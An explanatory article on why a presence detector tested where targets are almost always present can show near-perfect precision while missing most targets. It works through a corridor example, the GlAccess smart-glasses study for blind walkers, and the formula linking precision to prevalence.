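# Precision and recall when the target is almost always present: why a presence detector can be nearly always right and still miss most of what is there

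## What do precision and recall count in a presence detector?

Presence detection is the task of deciding whether a target, such as a person or an obstacle, is in a scene, without having to locate or count the targets. It is one of the simpler tasks in computer vision, and is used in smart doorbells and in lights that come on when someone enters a room. In *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (2021), a set of standard tests for models small enough to run on a microcontroller, the task is to decide "whether at least one person is in an image". Researchers commonly grade a presence detector by its precision, the share of its reports of a target that are right, and its recall, the share of targets that it detects.

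A camera on a pair of glasses can tell a blind person walking down a corridor that someone is ahead. Lee, Sato and colleagues (2021), in *Accessing Passersby Proxemic Signals through a Head-Worn Camera*, built such glasses and tested them with ten blind participants. One participant explained that people are sometimes quiet, so he does not know if they are approaching. Another liked knowing that somebody was there because it spared her "chattering with air", which had happened to her in daily life. Apple's *Detect people around you using Magnifier on iPhone* describes a function that signals nearby people by sound, speech or vibration, and more often as they come closer. AbilityNet, a British charity that helps disabled people use technology, has a guide to the iOS 26 version, which also finds doors and furniture. The guide repeats Apple's warning not to rely on the function for navigation.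 These products also give distance or direction, but in the glasses, at least, everything else depends on detecting presence, because the software must find a person before it can estimate how far away they are.

### The four outcomes

The camera takes a series of still images, called frames. To grade the detector, an evaluator needs to know whether each frame really contained a person, which a human annotator usually decides by looking, and whether the detector reported one. Both answers are yes or no, so each frame falls into one of four categories.

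- Hit: a person is there, and the detector reports a person. The textbook name is true positive (TP).
- Miss: a person is there, and the detector reports nothing. This is a false negative (FN).
- False alarm: nobody is there, and the detector reports a person. This is a false positive (FP).
- Correct silence: nobody is there, and the detector reports nothing. This is a true negative (TN).

Somebody has to decide whether a poster of a face counts as a person in the frame, and whether a tiny figure at the far end of the corridor does. Banbury, Njor and colleagues (2024) do not count a picture of a person as a person in *Wake Vision*, a collection of almost six million images for training and testing person detectors, and their test set leaves out people who fill less than 5% of the image. *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* sets its limit at 2.5%. Lee and colleagues were stricter on their detector and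 counted a frame as occupied if any part of a passerby's body was visible. These rules affect the scores because distant figures left out of the test are not counted as misses.

### A thousand frames

An invented example will serve throughout. A blind walker's glasses record 1,000 frames. Some part of a real person is visible in 950 of them, and the other 50 show a corridor with nobody in it. The detector does this:

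| | Detector reports a person | Detector reports nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person present | 323 hits | 627 misses | 950 |
| Nobody present | 2 false alarms | 48 correct silences | 50 |
| Total | 325 | 675 | 1,000 |

A table of this kind is a confusion matrix. All the basic measures are ratios of its cells:

| Measure | Also known as | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | base rate | (hits + misses) / all frames | 950 / 1,000 = 95% |
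| Recall | sensitivity, true positive rate | hits / (hits + misses) | 323 / 950 = 34% |
| False-alarm rate | false positive rate | false alarms / (false alarms + correct silences) | 2 / 50 = 4% |
| Specificity | true negative rate | correct silences / (false alarms + correct silences) | 48 / 50 = 96% |
| Precision | positive predictive value | hits / (hits + false alarms) | 323 / 325 = 99.4% |
| Negative predictive value | NPV | correct silences / (correct silences + misses) | 48 / 675 = 7.1% |

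Prevalence depends only on the test material. The other five describe what the detector did, and they differ in their denominators.

Recall, false-alarm rate and specificity divide by a row total, which is the number of cases where a person was there or the number where nobody was. Recall is the fraction of cases with a person present in which the detector reported one. The false-alarm rate is the fraction of cases with nobody present in which it reported one anyway, and specificity is one minus that rate. Precision and negative predictive value divide by a column total, which is the number of cases where the detector reported a person or the number where it reported nothing. Precision is the fraction of cases with a reported person in which someone was there, and negative predictive value is the fraction of cases with no report in which the corridor was empty. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026)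 make the same distinction in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, describing the row measures as conditioned on the actual class and the column measures as conditioned on the predicted class.

The distinction matters because an evaluator has the annotations and can work along the rows, while a wearer has only the output and has to guess the truth from it. In the example, a wearer who hears "person ahead" can believe it, since 323 of the 325 reports are right. A wearer who hears nothing learns very little, because 627 of the 675 silent frames had a person in them and only about one in fourteen showed an empty corridor.

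### What each measure leaves out

One detector had a precision of 99.4% and a recall of 34% on the same set of frames. Both figures can be correct because each formula includes only one kind of error. Precision is the number of hits divided by the hits plus the 2 false alarms, while recall is the number of hits divided by the hits plus the 627 misses.

If the walk had gone on longer and the detector had missed ten times as many people, 6,270 instead of 627, with the other three counts unchanged, recall would drop to 4.9% but precision would still be 323 / 325, or 99.4%. If the detector had instead raised a false alarm in all 50 empty frames, with the original counts of people detected and missed, recall would still be exactly 34%.

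Chicco and Jurman (2020) conclude in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* that no ratio of this kind can be fully informative, because each uses only two cells from a single row or column. Reporting precision and recall together helps, but the pair still covers only three cells and leaves out the correct silences. If the walk had included 48,000 correct silences instead of 48, precision and recall would be the same, while the false-alarm rate would fall from 4% to about 0.004%. To judge how the detector behaves in an empty corridor, a reader needs the false-alarm rate or the specificity, and also the number of empty frames behind it. Google cautions in its machine-learning course that the false-alarm rate means less when a test holds only one or two cases without the target. Even with the example's 50 empty frames, one more false alarm would raise the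 rate from 4% to 6%.

High precision with low recall also occurs in image classification. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a classifier trained on 90 pictures of trucks and 400 of every other class. It was usually right when it labelled something a truck, but it missed the vast majority of trucks, mostly labelling them automobiles. Its training had led it to use the truck label too rarely. A target that is almost always present can produce the same pair of scores for a different reason, and the scores alone do not show which reason applies to a given detector.

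### The threshold

Most detectors do not produce a yes or a no directly. They compute a score for each frame, often between 0 and 1, and a simple rule turns the score into an output:

report a person if score > threshold

The threshold is a number the designer picks. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of a spam filter with a threshold of 0.9999, which will hardly ever misfile a legitimate email but will probably let a lot of spam through.

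Raising the threshold removes some reports and adds none. A hit can become a miss, and a false alarm can become a correct silence, but not the reverse. Recall and the false-alarm rate can therefore only fall or stay the same. Precision usually rises, but it won't unless the removed reports were wrong more often than the remaining ones.

Baygin and colleagues show how much the choice of threshold can change a single model's precision and recall. They built a synthetic test of 2,000 cases, a tenth of which contained the target, and applied several thresholds to the same model scores. At a threshold of 0.280, recall was 95% and precision was 35.3%. At 0.568, recall was 78% and precision was 70.0%. Any precision or recall figure therefore describes a detector at a particular threshold.

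A conservative detector has a high threshold, so it produces few false alarms and many misses. The detector in the running example looks conservative, but we can't tell from the counts whether a lower threshold would recover many of its 627 misses. It would if those frames score just below the current threshold. If they score close to zero, a threshold low enough to catch them might flag most of the empty frames too.

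### Rare targets and common targets

Class imbalance means that one class heavily outnumbers the other. Most machine learning teaching on it assumes that the target is the rare class. Google's *Datasets* uses the examples of fraudulent card purchases, which may be under 0.1% of transactions, and a rare virus, which may affect under 0.01% of patients. *Learning under Localized Minority Imbalance* (2026) also describes applications in which the minority class is the one of interest, including fraud detection, medical diagnosis and predicting which customers will cancel. Chicco and Jurman note that the abnormal class is usually the one labeled "positive".

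The usual warning about accuracy (the share of all cases that a model gets right) follows from that assumption. Google points out that if the target turns up 1% of the time, a model that always answers "no" is right in 99% of cases and useless. Students learn from this to distrust accuracy and to look at precision and recall. That is sensible advice when the target is rare, because high precision is then hard to achieve. There are so many cases without the target that even a modest false-alarm rate produces many false alarms.

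With a common target, the difficulty moves to another cell of the table. Baygin and colleagues work through a rare-target case that also has 1,000 items, with 80 hits, 20 misses, 90 false alarms and 810 correct silences. Beside the corridor example it looks like this:

| | Rare target | Common target (corridor) |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with the target | 100 of 1,000 | 950 of 1,000 |
| Recall | 80% | 34% |
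| False-alarm rate | 10% | 4% |
| Precision | 47.1% | 99.4% |
| Negative predictive value | 97.6% | 7.1% |

The rare-target model finds four in five of its targets, but more than half of its reports are wrong. The corridor detector is almost always right when it reports a target, but it finds only one in three. Someone who treats precision as the harder score to do well on would pick the corridor detector fairly confidently. Its weak score is its negative predictive value, which neither precision nor recall measures.

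This depends partly on which class is called the target. If the detector in the corridor example had to find empty corridors instead, the same decisions would give 48 hits, 2 misses, 627 false alarms and 323 correct silences. Its recall would be 96%, which was the specificity before, and its precision would be 7.1%, which was the negative predictive value. This is the textbook problem of a scarce target and many false alarms, which anyone with the standard training would spot at once. Baygin and colleagues make the same swap on another set of 1,000 cases. Their counts give a precision of 66.7% when the scarce class is the target and 98.9% when the common class is, although the decisions are the same.

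A walker needs glasses that announce people, not empty corridors. Presence detection can still be tested on balanced data, as in the *Wake Vision* test set of Banbury and colleagues, which has 27,881 images with a person and the same number without. A prevalence of 95% comes from the setting in which someone collected the frames. In the corridor used by Lee and colleagues, for example, a passerby was always coming towards the wearer, and the glasses scored a precision of 1.0 with a recall of 0.33. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) write in *Prevalence Determines Precision* that when prevalence is close to 1, "even a badly broken detector looks flawless".

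## How did one pair of smart glasses reach perfect precision and miss two thirds of the frames?

Lee and colleagues built their prototype, GlAccess, to help blind people start conversations with passersby. They collected the data just before the COVID-19 pandemic and published the results in 2021. The scores come from one early device, and a current detector might do much better on the same pictures.

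### From photo to spoken message

GlAccess used Vuzix Blade smart glasses, whose camera covers about 64 degrees from side to side. Once a second, the glasses sent a photo to a server, where a face detector called MTCNN (Multi-task Cascaded Convolutional Networks) drew a box around any face it found. MTCNN dates from 2016 and was trained on 393,703 faces. GlAccess took a box to mean that a person was there and had no other way of detecting one, so it would miss a passerby whose torso filled the picture but whose head was cut off.

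The other estimates all came from the same box. The system estimated distance from the box's height, using a simple formula that the researchers had fitted to photos of six contributors from their lab, taken in the corridor they later used for the test. It estimated position (left, middle or right) from the box's centre. A small extra classifier predicted whether the person was looking at the wearer. A typical message was "a person is near on the left, not looking at you", where "near" meant within 16 feet (5 metres).

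The glasses did not repeat an estimate that matched the previous frame's. In an earlier paper on the same prototype, *Pedestrian Detection with Wearable Cameras for the Blind*, Lee, Sato and colleagues (2020) explain that the glasses also stayed silent when they detected nobody, and dropped a new message if they were still speaking. So silence could mean an empty corridor, a missed person, or a person the glasses had already announced.

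### Eighty walks down a corridor

The ten participants were aged 49 to 73. Nine were totally blind and one was legally blind. Each walked eight times along a corridor 20 metres long and 2 metres wide, and each time a different sighted person approached from the other end. Four of the eight sighted people were strangers recruited on the spot and four were members of the research lab. If the glasses detected someone, the blind participant was to ask that person for the number of a nearby office.

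That made 80 meetings. Each involved a single passerby because the prototype could handle only one person at a time. According to the 2020 paper, the researchers asked half of the passersby to look at their phones as they walked. This may have made some faces harder to detect, since a person reading a phone usually looks down.

The researchers then annotated the frames by hand. For each frame, one of them marked whether the passerby's head, torso, arms or legs were visible, whether the passerby was looking at the wearer, and who was speaking. Two researchers labelled position and distance independently and then settled their disagreements. The distance categories were within 6 feet, "near" (6 to 16 feet) and "far" (beyond 16 feet). Their initial labels agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 for distance and 0.90 for position. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.)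 Presence has no kappa because the researchers considered it unambiguous and left it to one annotator. That is probably reasonable for a person ten feet away but less clearly so for a blurred arm at the edge of a frame, although such frames were few.

The paper mentions "more than 1,700" frames sent to the server, and later an analysis of 3,175 frames. It does not explain the difference or state which set the detection scores come from. The totals average about 21 and 40 frames per walk over 80 walks.

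### The scores

| Estimate | Frames counted | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Any body part visible | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Presence | Head visible | 1.0 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Position | Someone present | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Position | Someone detected | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Distance | Someone present | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Distance | Someone detected | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
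| Head pose | Someone detected | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number that stays close to the lower of the two. (The position and distance scores seem to be averages over the categories, which would explain how the last F1 for distance can be lower than both its precision and its recall.)

The two rows for position describe the same left-middle-right estimates. Recall was 0.30 over all frames with a person in them and 0.84 over the frames in which the face detector had found someone. The second figure is higher only because it leaves out the two thirds of frames where there was no box from which to estimate position.

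An engineer can see from the 0.84 that the position step works fairly well and that the face detector needs fixing. A wearer would care more about the 0.30, which is roughly how often the glasses correctly placed a person who was in view. Lee and colleagues helpfully report both figures for position, but for head pose they report only the figure for detected frames. If the detector finds about a third of the visible heads and the next step gets 77% of those right, the head pose figure over all frames would be roughly a quarter.

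Presence has no "someone detected" row, and such a row would be meaningless. It would include only frames in which the detector found someone, so recall would be 1 whatever the detector's quality. The 2020 paper had a similar problem. The researchers scored only the images that had led to a spoken message, and they reported F-scores of 0.772 for names, 0.778 for gender, 0.775 for head pose and 1.0 for position. They explained the 1.0 by noting that whenever the system detected a face, the face was a pedestrian's. But a missed passerby produced no message, and so no image to score. A reader of only the 2020 paper would not have known that the glasses missed most of the frames with a person in them.

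### Where the perfect precision came from

In a footnote, Lee and colleagues called the precision of 1.0 unsurprising for two reasons. The overwhelming majority of frames contained a person, "since there was always a passerby coming towards the blind participants". The corridor also had nothing the detector could mistake for a person, such as photos of people on the walls.

The number and difficulty of the chances to raise a false alarm both help explain the perfect precision, but the paper also leaves unclear whether the calculation included empty frames. The table describes the two presence rows as "across all frames where a body part was present" and "across all frames where head was present". Taken literally, this means that every empty frame was left out. A false alarm can only happen in an empty frame, so precision would then be 1.0 by definition, even for a detector that reported a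 person at random. However, the footnote describes a task with two classes, presence and no presence, which suggests that empty frames were included.

The paper also doesn't give the number of empty frames, but its other figures allow an estimate. For each participant, it lists the percentage of frames that showed each combination of body parts, including none, separately for when the passerby was approaching and when the two were talking. These percentages closely fit small whole numbers of frames. For one participant's conversations, they are 13.9%, 5.6%, 1.4%, 1.4%, 1.4% and 76.4%, which match 10, 4, 1, 1, 1 and 55 frames out of 72.

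The same calculation for all ten participants gives about 2,700 frames, of which about 270 show no part of the passerby. As a partial check, the paper also breaks the conversation frames down by distance, and those percentages fit the same total of 491 frames with someone in view.

So prevalence was probably around 90%, somewhat below the 95% of the invented corridor in the previous section. This reconstruction could be off, particularly because it leaves some 450 of the 3,175 frames unaccounted for. If those were recorded after the passerby had gone, there were more empty frames than in this reconstruction.

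### How far away the missed people were

The researchers attributed 80% of the misses to distance, because the passerby was more than 16 feet away and the face was too small to detect. The published numbers also limit how well the glasses could have worked at close range.

Take 100 frames with a person in them.

- The detector catches 33 and misses 67.
- Of the 67 misses, 80% are beyond 16 feet. That is about 54 frames, which leaves about 13 misses within 16 feet.
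- The paper does not give the distance of the 33 hits. The most favourable assumption is that all of them were within 16 feet.
- In that case there were about 46 frames within 16 feet, and the detector caught 33 of them, or 71%.

The same calculation with the recall for visible heads, 0.34, gives 47 frames and 72%. Recall within 16 feet was therefore at most about 72%, so the detector missed more than a quarter of the people at close range even on the kindest reading. (This treats the other 20% of misses as close ones. If some of them were also far away but had another cause, the limit would be a little higher.)

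The true figure was probably lower, because some of the hits must have been far away. The glasses had a separate message for "far", and the two people started at opposite ends of a 66-foot corridor. In the reconstructed counts, the person was within 16 feet in about 850 of some 2,450 occupied frames, or 35 in every 100. If 13 of those 35 were misses, recall was about 60% within 16 feet and a little under 20% beyond it. I put less weight on these two figures than on the 72%, because they assume that the scores and the body-part percentages describe the same frames.

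Recall at close range matters because the detector has so little time. If the wearer and a passerby each walk towards the other at one metre per second, they cover the last 16 feet between them in about two and a half seconds, so at one photo a second the detector gets two or three attempts. But the wearer may need only one hit, and a detector that misses most frames can still announce most people at some point during their approach. The paper does not report how many of the 80 passersby the glasses announced at least once, which may be the most important number for the wearer.

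The distant misses led Lee and colleagues to ask how far away a system should detect people. The answer affects the score as well as the design. If they had decided beforehand to exclude frames where the person was more than 16 feet away, the same detector on the same walks would have had a recall between 60% and 72% instead of 33%.

### People outside the picture

Recall covers only the frames in which some part of the passerby was visible. If the wearer's head was turned and the passerby stood just outside the picture, the annotator marked the frame as empty, and the detector was correct to report no one, even though the wearer heard nothing about a person standing next to them. Recall therefore excludes these framing failures and counts only failures to recognise someone who is in the picture.

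At a distance, framing was hardly a problem. When the passerby was more than 6 feet away, the camera caught some part of them in 98% of frames, and the head in 98% too. Within 6 feet it caught the head in 56% of frames and any part of the body in 66%. These averages hide very large differences between people. One participant, who tended to walk fast, had the passerby's head in view in only 10% of close frames. For the legally blind participant it was 92%. (It is not clear how the researchers assigned a distance to frames without a passerby, which their annotation scheme marks as "n/a", so the close-range percentages may be less exact than they look.)

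Many participants moved their heads from side to side as they walked, especially while talking. Three participants who had been blind from birth and had never used a wearable camera often had the passerby's head out of the camera's view during conversation, one of them in 91% of frames. A fixed camera showed that these participants were next to the passerby but not facing them.

Framing reduced overall recall only slightly. If the 270 or so empty frames count as misses, because a passerby was in the corridor at the time, recall falls from 0.33 to about 0.30. About 190 of those frames come from conversations, when the wearer already knew that somebody was there. While the passerby was approaching, only about 4% of frames had nobody in them. For announcing a stranger, then, the main fault in this corridor was recognition at a distance. Framing would matter more for a device meant to keep track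 of a person close by, or to help with social distancing, which the researchers added to their analysis when the pandemic began.

Frames that showed a body but no head were also a minor problem. By the same reconstruction, they made up about 3% of the occupied frames, which fits the small gap between the two recall figures, 0.33 and 0.34. A detector that recognised bodies as well as faces would gain little from these frames, though it might recognise some of the distant people whose faces were too small to detect.

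Stearns and Thieme (2018), in *Automated Person Detection in Dynamic Scenes to Assist People with Vision Impairments*, had already measured separately how often people were in view and how often the software detected them. They filmed a staged meeting of five people for about eight minutes with four cameras, two of them worn on the head of a sixth person. One of the head-worn cameras was a HoloLens headset with a narrow, 45-degree view. It regularly captured only the two people sitting in front of the wearer, and each of them in at most 75% of frames. When a person was visible, the software detected them in 56.8% of frames on average. Multiplying the two rates suggests that the headset would have reported even the best-placed person less than half of the time. With the other cameras, the software detected visible people in up to 96.9% of frames.

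The false positive rate was at most 2% for every camera, so here too the detector rarely reported someone who was not there. However, the study was a small pilot, and the wearer was a sighted person in a blindfold. Stearns and Thieme acknowledge that a blind person may move their head quite differently.

The Maryland group behind GlAccess later found the same framing problem in a different setting. In *From the Lab to People's Home*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2022) had 12 blind people wear the same model of glasses at home while they sat and used a phone to photograph objects. An annotator reviewed the ten complete recordings and judged that, on average, 58.7% of the frames showed the activity fully. Averages for individual participants ranged from 20% to 97%. People who had lost their sight later in life tended to point their face at the phone, while those born blind often turned an ear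 towards it to hear the screen reader. The study involved no detector, so it has no bearing on the recall of 0.33, but it suggests that the framing failures in the corridor were not specific to that task.

The corridor study also appears as a chapter in its first author's dissertation, *Egocentric Vision in Assistive Technologies For and By the Blind* (Lee, 2022). *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (Hong and Kacorri, 2024) examines what blind people do when a camera misidentifies an object. None of this later work repeats the corridor test with a newer detector.

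One of the 2021 paper's suggestions was a wider lens, which would catch people at the wearer's side. But it would also spread the same number of pixels over a larger scene, so a face at the far end of the corridor would get fewer of them, and small faces were already the main cause of misses. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off in *Camera Configuration for Wearable Electronic Travel Aids Supporting Urban Mobility*. They collected 1,486 minutes of street video and simulated how many pixels a hazard would occupy over time in cameras with different fields of view. With a wider lens, GlAccess would probably have needed a higher-resolution camera to keep recall at a distance from falling further.

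## Why does precision rise when the target is almost always present?

Lee and colleagues say GlAccess achieved perfect precision partly because few frames in their corridor were empty. A short formula gives the size of that effect.

### From four counts to a formula

Take a test of N frames, and write π for prevalence, R for recall and F for the false-alarm rate. There are πN frames with a person in them. The detector reports a person in a fraction R of these, which makes πRN hits. There are (1 − π)N empty frames, and the detector reports a person in a fraction F of these, which makes (1 − π)FN false alarms. In hits / (hits + false alarms), N appears in every term and cancels out:

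precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

For the invented walk of 1,000 frames, π is 0.95, R is 0.34 and F is 0.04. The formula gives a precision of 0.323 / (0.323 + 0.002), or 99.4%, the same as the direct count.

R and F do not depend on π, because each is computed from a single row of the confusion matrix. If the walk had twice as many occupied frames of the same kind, hits and misses would both double and recall would stay at 34%. Precision combines the hits from one row with the false alarms from the other, so it depends on the relative size of the two rows.

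The same formula is easier to use as a ratio of right reports to wrong ones:

right reports / wrong reports = (occupied frames / empty frames) × (R / F)

R / F is 8.5 for this detector, and the corridor walk had 19 occupied frames for every empty one. Multiplying the two gives about 160 right reports for each wrong one, and the larger factor, 19, comes from how often the corridor was occupied.

### The same detector in emptier places

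Suppose the same detector now records 1,000 frames in each of three places, with R and F unchanged.

| Prevalence | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Precision | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 323 | 627 | 2 | 99.4% | 7.1% |
| 50% | 170 | 330 | 20 | 89.5% | 59.3% |
| 5% | 17 | 33 | 38 | 30.9% | 96.5% |

In the emptiest place, more than two thirds of the reports are wrong. The detector misses 66% of the occupied frames in all three places. Negative predictive value falls as precision rises, so when only 5% of frames are occupied, a wearer can trust the absence of a report more than a report.

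The calculation assumes that occupied frames are equally difficult everywhere, and that empty frames are too. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) makes the same assumption in its model, where the inputs within each class keep the same distribution and only the share of each class changes. Real places also differ in what their frames contain. A shopping street has mannequins and posters, which could raise F, and it may have more people close to the camera, which could raise R.

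The formula can still work well on real data. Huang and colleagues ran one detector on three datasets, each linked to a different US economic announcement. The target was present in 100%, 82% and 10.5% of cases, and precision was 1.000, 0.910 and 0.183 respectively. For the third dataset, the formula predicted 0.177, while averaging the first two precisions would have given about 0.955, more than five times the true value. The detector was poor, with a false-alarm rate of 36%, but no one could have known that from its precision on the first two datasets.

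### Guessing, and tests without empty frames

A detector that guesses at random reports a person at the same rate in occupied and empty frames, so R equals F. The two cancel out of the formula, so precision equals π, apart from luck, however often the detector guesses "yes". On the invented walk, an always-yes baseline, which reports a person in every frame, would have 95% precision and 100% recall. The detector's 99.4% precision is therefore only 4.4 percentage points better than guessing.

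The same is roughly true of average precision, which averages precision over the possible thresholds. Baygin and colleagues calculated that ranking cases at random would score 0.512 on average when the target was present in half the cases, and 0.011 when it was present in 1%.

*IKIWISI* (Islam, Reza and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for judging by eye how well a model recognises objects in video. One of the five "models" in the study tossed a coin for each object in each frame. The participants chose which objects to test, and for some choices the coin got a fairly high F1, though never above 0.7. The researchers attributed the high scores to chance, but high prevalence could also have produced them. A coin has a recall of 0.5 and a precision equal to the prevalence, π, so its expected F1 is π / (π + 0.5). That rises to 0.67 if the chosen objects are in every frame, and users of the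 tool typically chose objects that were visible in several frames. The participants still consistently rated the coin lowest. They could also test "spy" objects, such as snow or a turnstile, which they knew were absent.

At the other limit, the test has no empty frames, so π is 1 and the formula gives a precision of R / R, or 1, for any detector that makes a report. Close to this limit, the share of reports that are wrong is approximately (1 − π) × F / R, so halving the number of empty frames roughly halves that share.

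Even a detector that did worse than guessing would have high precision when the target is almost always present. If it caught 34% of the occupied frames but raised a false alarm in every empty one, its precision would be 86.6% at 95% prevalence and 97.1% at 99%.

### Adjusting precision to another setting

The formula applies at every threshold, so it can also predict how the whole precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold changes, will shift when the proportion of positive cases changes. Williams (2021), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, tested this on simulated data. He trained a simple classifier and drew its curve for a test set with 5,000 cases of each class, then used the formula to predict the curve for a set with 500 positive and 5,000 negative cases. The prediction agreed well with the curve he measured, and he attributed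 the remaining differences to the smaller number of positive cases.

Williams remarked that this ability to predict the curve did not seem to be well known. In an example from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a model's average precision falls from 0.918 to 0.463 when the number of negative cases rises from 100 to 1,900 and the 100 positive cases stay the same.

Both examples make the target rarer, which is the usual concern. Making the target more common raises the precision-recall curve. At 95% prevalence, any detector that beats guessing at every threshold has precision between 0.95 and 1 along its whole curve. If the precision axis runs from 0 to 1, good and bad detectors both look like nearly flat lines along the top of the graph.

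Williams explains that the class ratio in the training data, by contrast, shifts the threshold of a classifier that outputs probabilities but should leave its test curve unchanged.

An evaluator who has only the raw counts can use a version of the formula in *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (Brabec and Machlica, 2018). It multiplies the hits by the ratio of real to test prevalence, and the false alarms by the ratio of the real to the test share of empty cases. Adjusting the invented walk from 95% to 20% prevalence changes the 323 hits to 68 and the 2 false alarms to 32, which gives a precision of 68%.

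Brabec and Machlica worried about tests that contain too many targets. Researchers often keep every example of a rare class and discard most of the common one, which makes the precision they report too optimistic for real use. In one of their examples, a detector catches every target and has a false-alarm rate of 1%, but half of its alerts are false when there is one target for every hundred other cases. Testing in a corridor where someone is always approaching inflates precision in the same way, even though nobody discarded any frames.

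Another way to match the real prevalence is to discard test cases until the ratio is right, but Brabec and colleagues advise against this. They used an image classifier to find agamas, a kind of lizard, which appeared in one image in a thousand, and wanted to know the classifier's precision at a prevalence of one in a hundred. They made 30 random selections of about 5,000 images with the right ratio, and the resulting curves varied considerably. Keeping all the images and applying the formula avoided this extra noise. Discarding cases causes the same problem when the target is common. Balancing the invented walk would mean discarding 900 of the 950 occupied frames, leaving only 50 for estimating recall.

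The adjusted figure still depends on how well the test measured F. One more false alarm in the 50 empty frames would cut the precision at 5% prevalence from 31% to 23%. GlAccess had no false alarms, so the formula gives a precision of 1.0 at every prevalence, but that result is only as reliable as the corridor test's estimate that F is zero.

Prevalence can also change which of two detectors scores better. Brabec and colleagues show this for F1 and for the area under the precision-recall curve. Suppose a less cautious detector has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%:

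| | Cautious detector | Less cautious detector |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 34% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 4% | 20% |
| Precision at 95% prevalence | 99.4% | 98.7% |
| F1 at 95% prevalence | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| Precision at 5% prevalence | 30.9% | 17.4% |
| F1 at 5% prevalence | 0.32 | 0.29 |

The less cautious detector has the better F1 where people are common, and the cautious one has a slightly better F1 where they are rare. At 95% prevalence, a false-alarm rate five times as high lowers precision by less than one point. Anyone choosing between the two on precision alone would pick the cautious detector and lose more than half of the hits.

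### A smart office at 33% and at 95%

Amaxilatis, Sarantakos and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Data Spaces to Build Intelligent Smart City Infrastructures*, tested a presence detector in a place that was usually empty. It inferred occupancy from temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide, without a camera. They trained it on two existing datasets and ran it on live data from their own office. People were present in 4,968 of 15,000 samples, or 33%. Precision was 0.59 and recall was 0.50.

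The detector correctly identified 83% of the empty samples, so its false-alarm rate was about 17%. The precision and recall imply the same rate. A recall of 0.50 means about 2,484 hits, and with that many hits, a precision of 0.59 means about 1,726 false alarms, which is 17% of the 10,032 empty samples.

Here is the same detector with the office occupied 95% of the time:

| | As tested | If occupied 95% of the time |
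|---|---|---|
| Occupied samples | 4,968 of 15,000 | 14,250 of 15,000 |
| Recall | 50% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 17% | 17% |
| Missed samples | about 2,500 | about 7,100 |
| Precision | 59% | 98% |
| Precision of an always-yes baseline | 33% | 95% |
| Negative predictive value | 77% | 8% |

Precision rises from a mediocre 59% to 98%, while the number of misses almost triples.

F would probably rise above 17% in such a busy office. Carbon dioxide takes time to clear, and most of the empty samples would come from short breaks, when the level was still high. But this hardly affects the conclusion, because precision would still be 90% even if the detector raised a false alarm in every empty sample.

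The detector had done much better on test data from the two original datasets, with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.97. Prevalence cannot explain the fall in recall to 0.50, so the detector must have worked less well on the office data. Amaxilatis and colleagues suggest that different sensors may be partly responsible. Precision probably fell both because the detector worked less well and because the office was occupied less often. The published accuracy of 0.94 implies that at least about 60% of the original test samples were occupied, so moving to an emptier office would have lowered precision even if the detector had worked equally well.

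### High precision with a rare target

A detector can also have high precision and low recall where targets are uncommon. In *Identifying Crucial Objects in Blind and Low-Vision Individuals' Navigation*, Islam, Kabir and colleagues (2024) labelled each of 90 objects, such as benches and kerbs, as present or absent in frames from videos of blind people getting around. They scored seven models against these labels.

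One of the models, GPV-1, had a precision of 0.227 and a recall of 0.807. These scores mean that at most about 27% of the labels were "present". If more had been, a model with that recall would have had a higher precision, even with the false positive rate F at its maximum of 1. So most of the objects were absent from most of the frames.

Another model, YOLO V7, had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.16, similar to the GlAccess result. Islam and colleagues blame its weak results on the fact that it can name only 12 of the 90 objects, which suggests that they scored it on all 90. If so, its false-alarm rate was below 0.4%, less than a tenth of the rate in the invented corridor. At 5% prevalence it would still have a precision of about 70%, compared with 31% for the corridor detector. YOLO V7's precision was high because it rarely named an object that wasn't there. A reader needs the prevalence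 to distinguish this from precision that is high mostly because the target is almost always present in the test.

### Precision in the wearer's own life

If a wearer has people in front of her 95% of the time, and the test had the same prevalence and frames of similar difficulty to what she encounters, then 99.4% of the reports she hears are right. She doesn't need a figure adjusted to an empty corridor. Brabec and Machlica also recommend precision when alerts go straight to a person with limited time to deal with them, such as a doctor or a security analyst.

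But prevalence changes during the day. Suppose the wearer spends an hour in a busy street at 95% prevalence and an hour in a quiet building at 5%. Over the two hours, 89.5% of the reports are right, but only 31% of those made in the quiet building are. A stranger in the quiet building may be the person she most wants to know about.

Precision also can't tell her how many people the glasses miss, even if the test matches her life exactly. At a given prevalence it depends only on the ratio of R to F, so these three detectors have the same precision everywhere:

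| Recall | False-alarm rate | R / F | Precision at 95% prevalence | Occupied frames missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 10% | 8.5 | 99.4% | 15% |
| 34% | 4% | 8.5 | 99.4% | 66% |
| 3.4% | 0.4% | 8.5 | 99.4% | 96.6% |

Unlike the doctor and the analyst in Brabec and Machlica's examples, a blind wearer cares about the cases that raise no alert, because she may take silence to mean that the way is clear. With the last of these detectors, the glasses would be silent in about 29 of every 30 frames that contained a person.

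## How much does a precision of 1.0 prove about false alarms?

A false alarm can only happen in an empty frame, so the detector had only 50 chances to raise one in the 1,000 frames of the invented walk. We can't learn anything about false alarms from the other 950 frames, however many people the detector finds in them.

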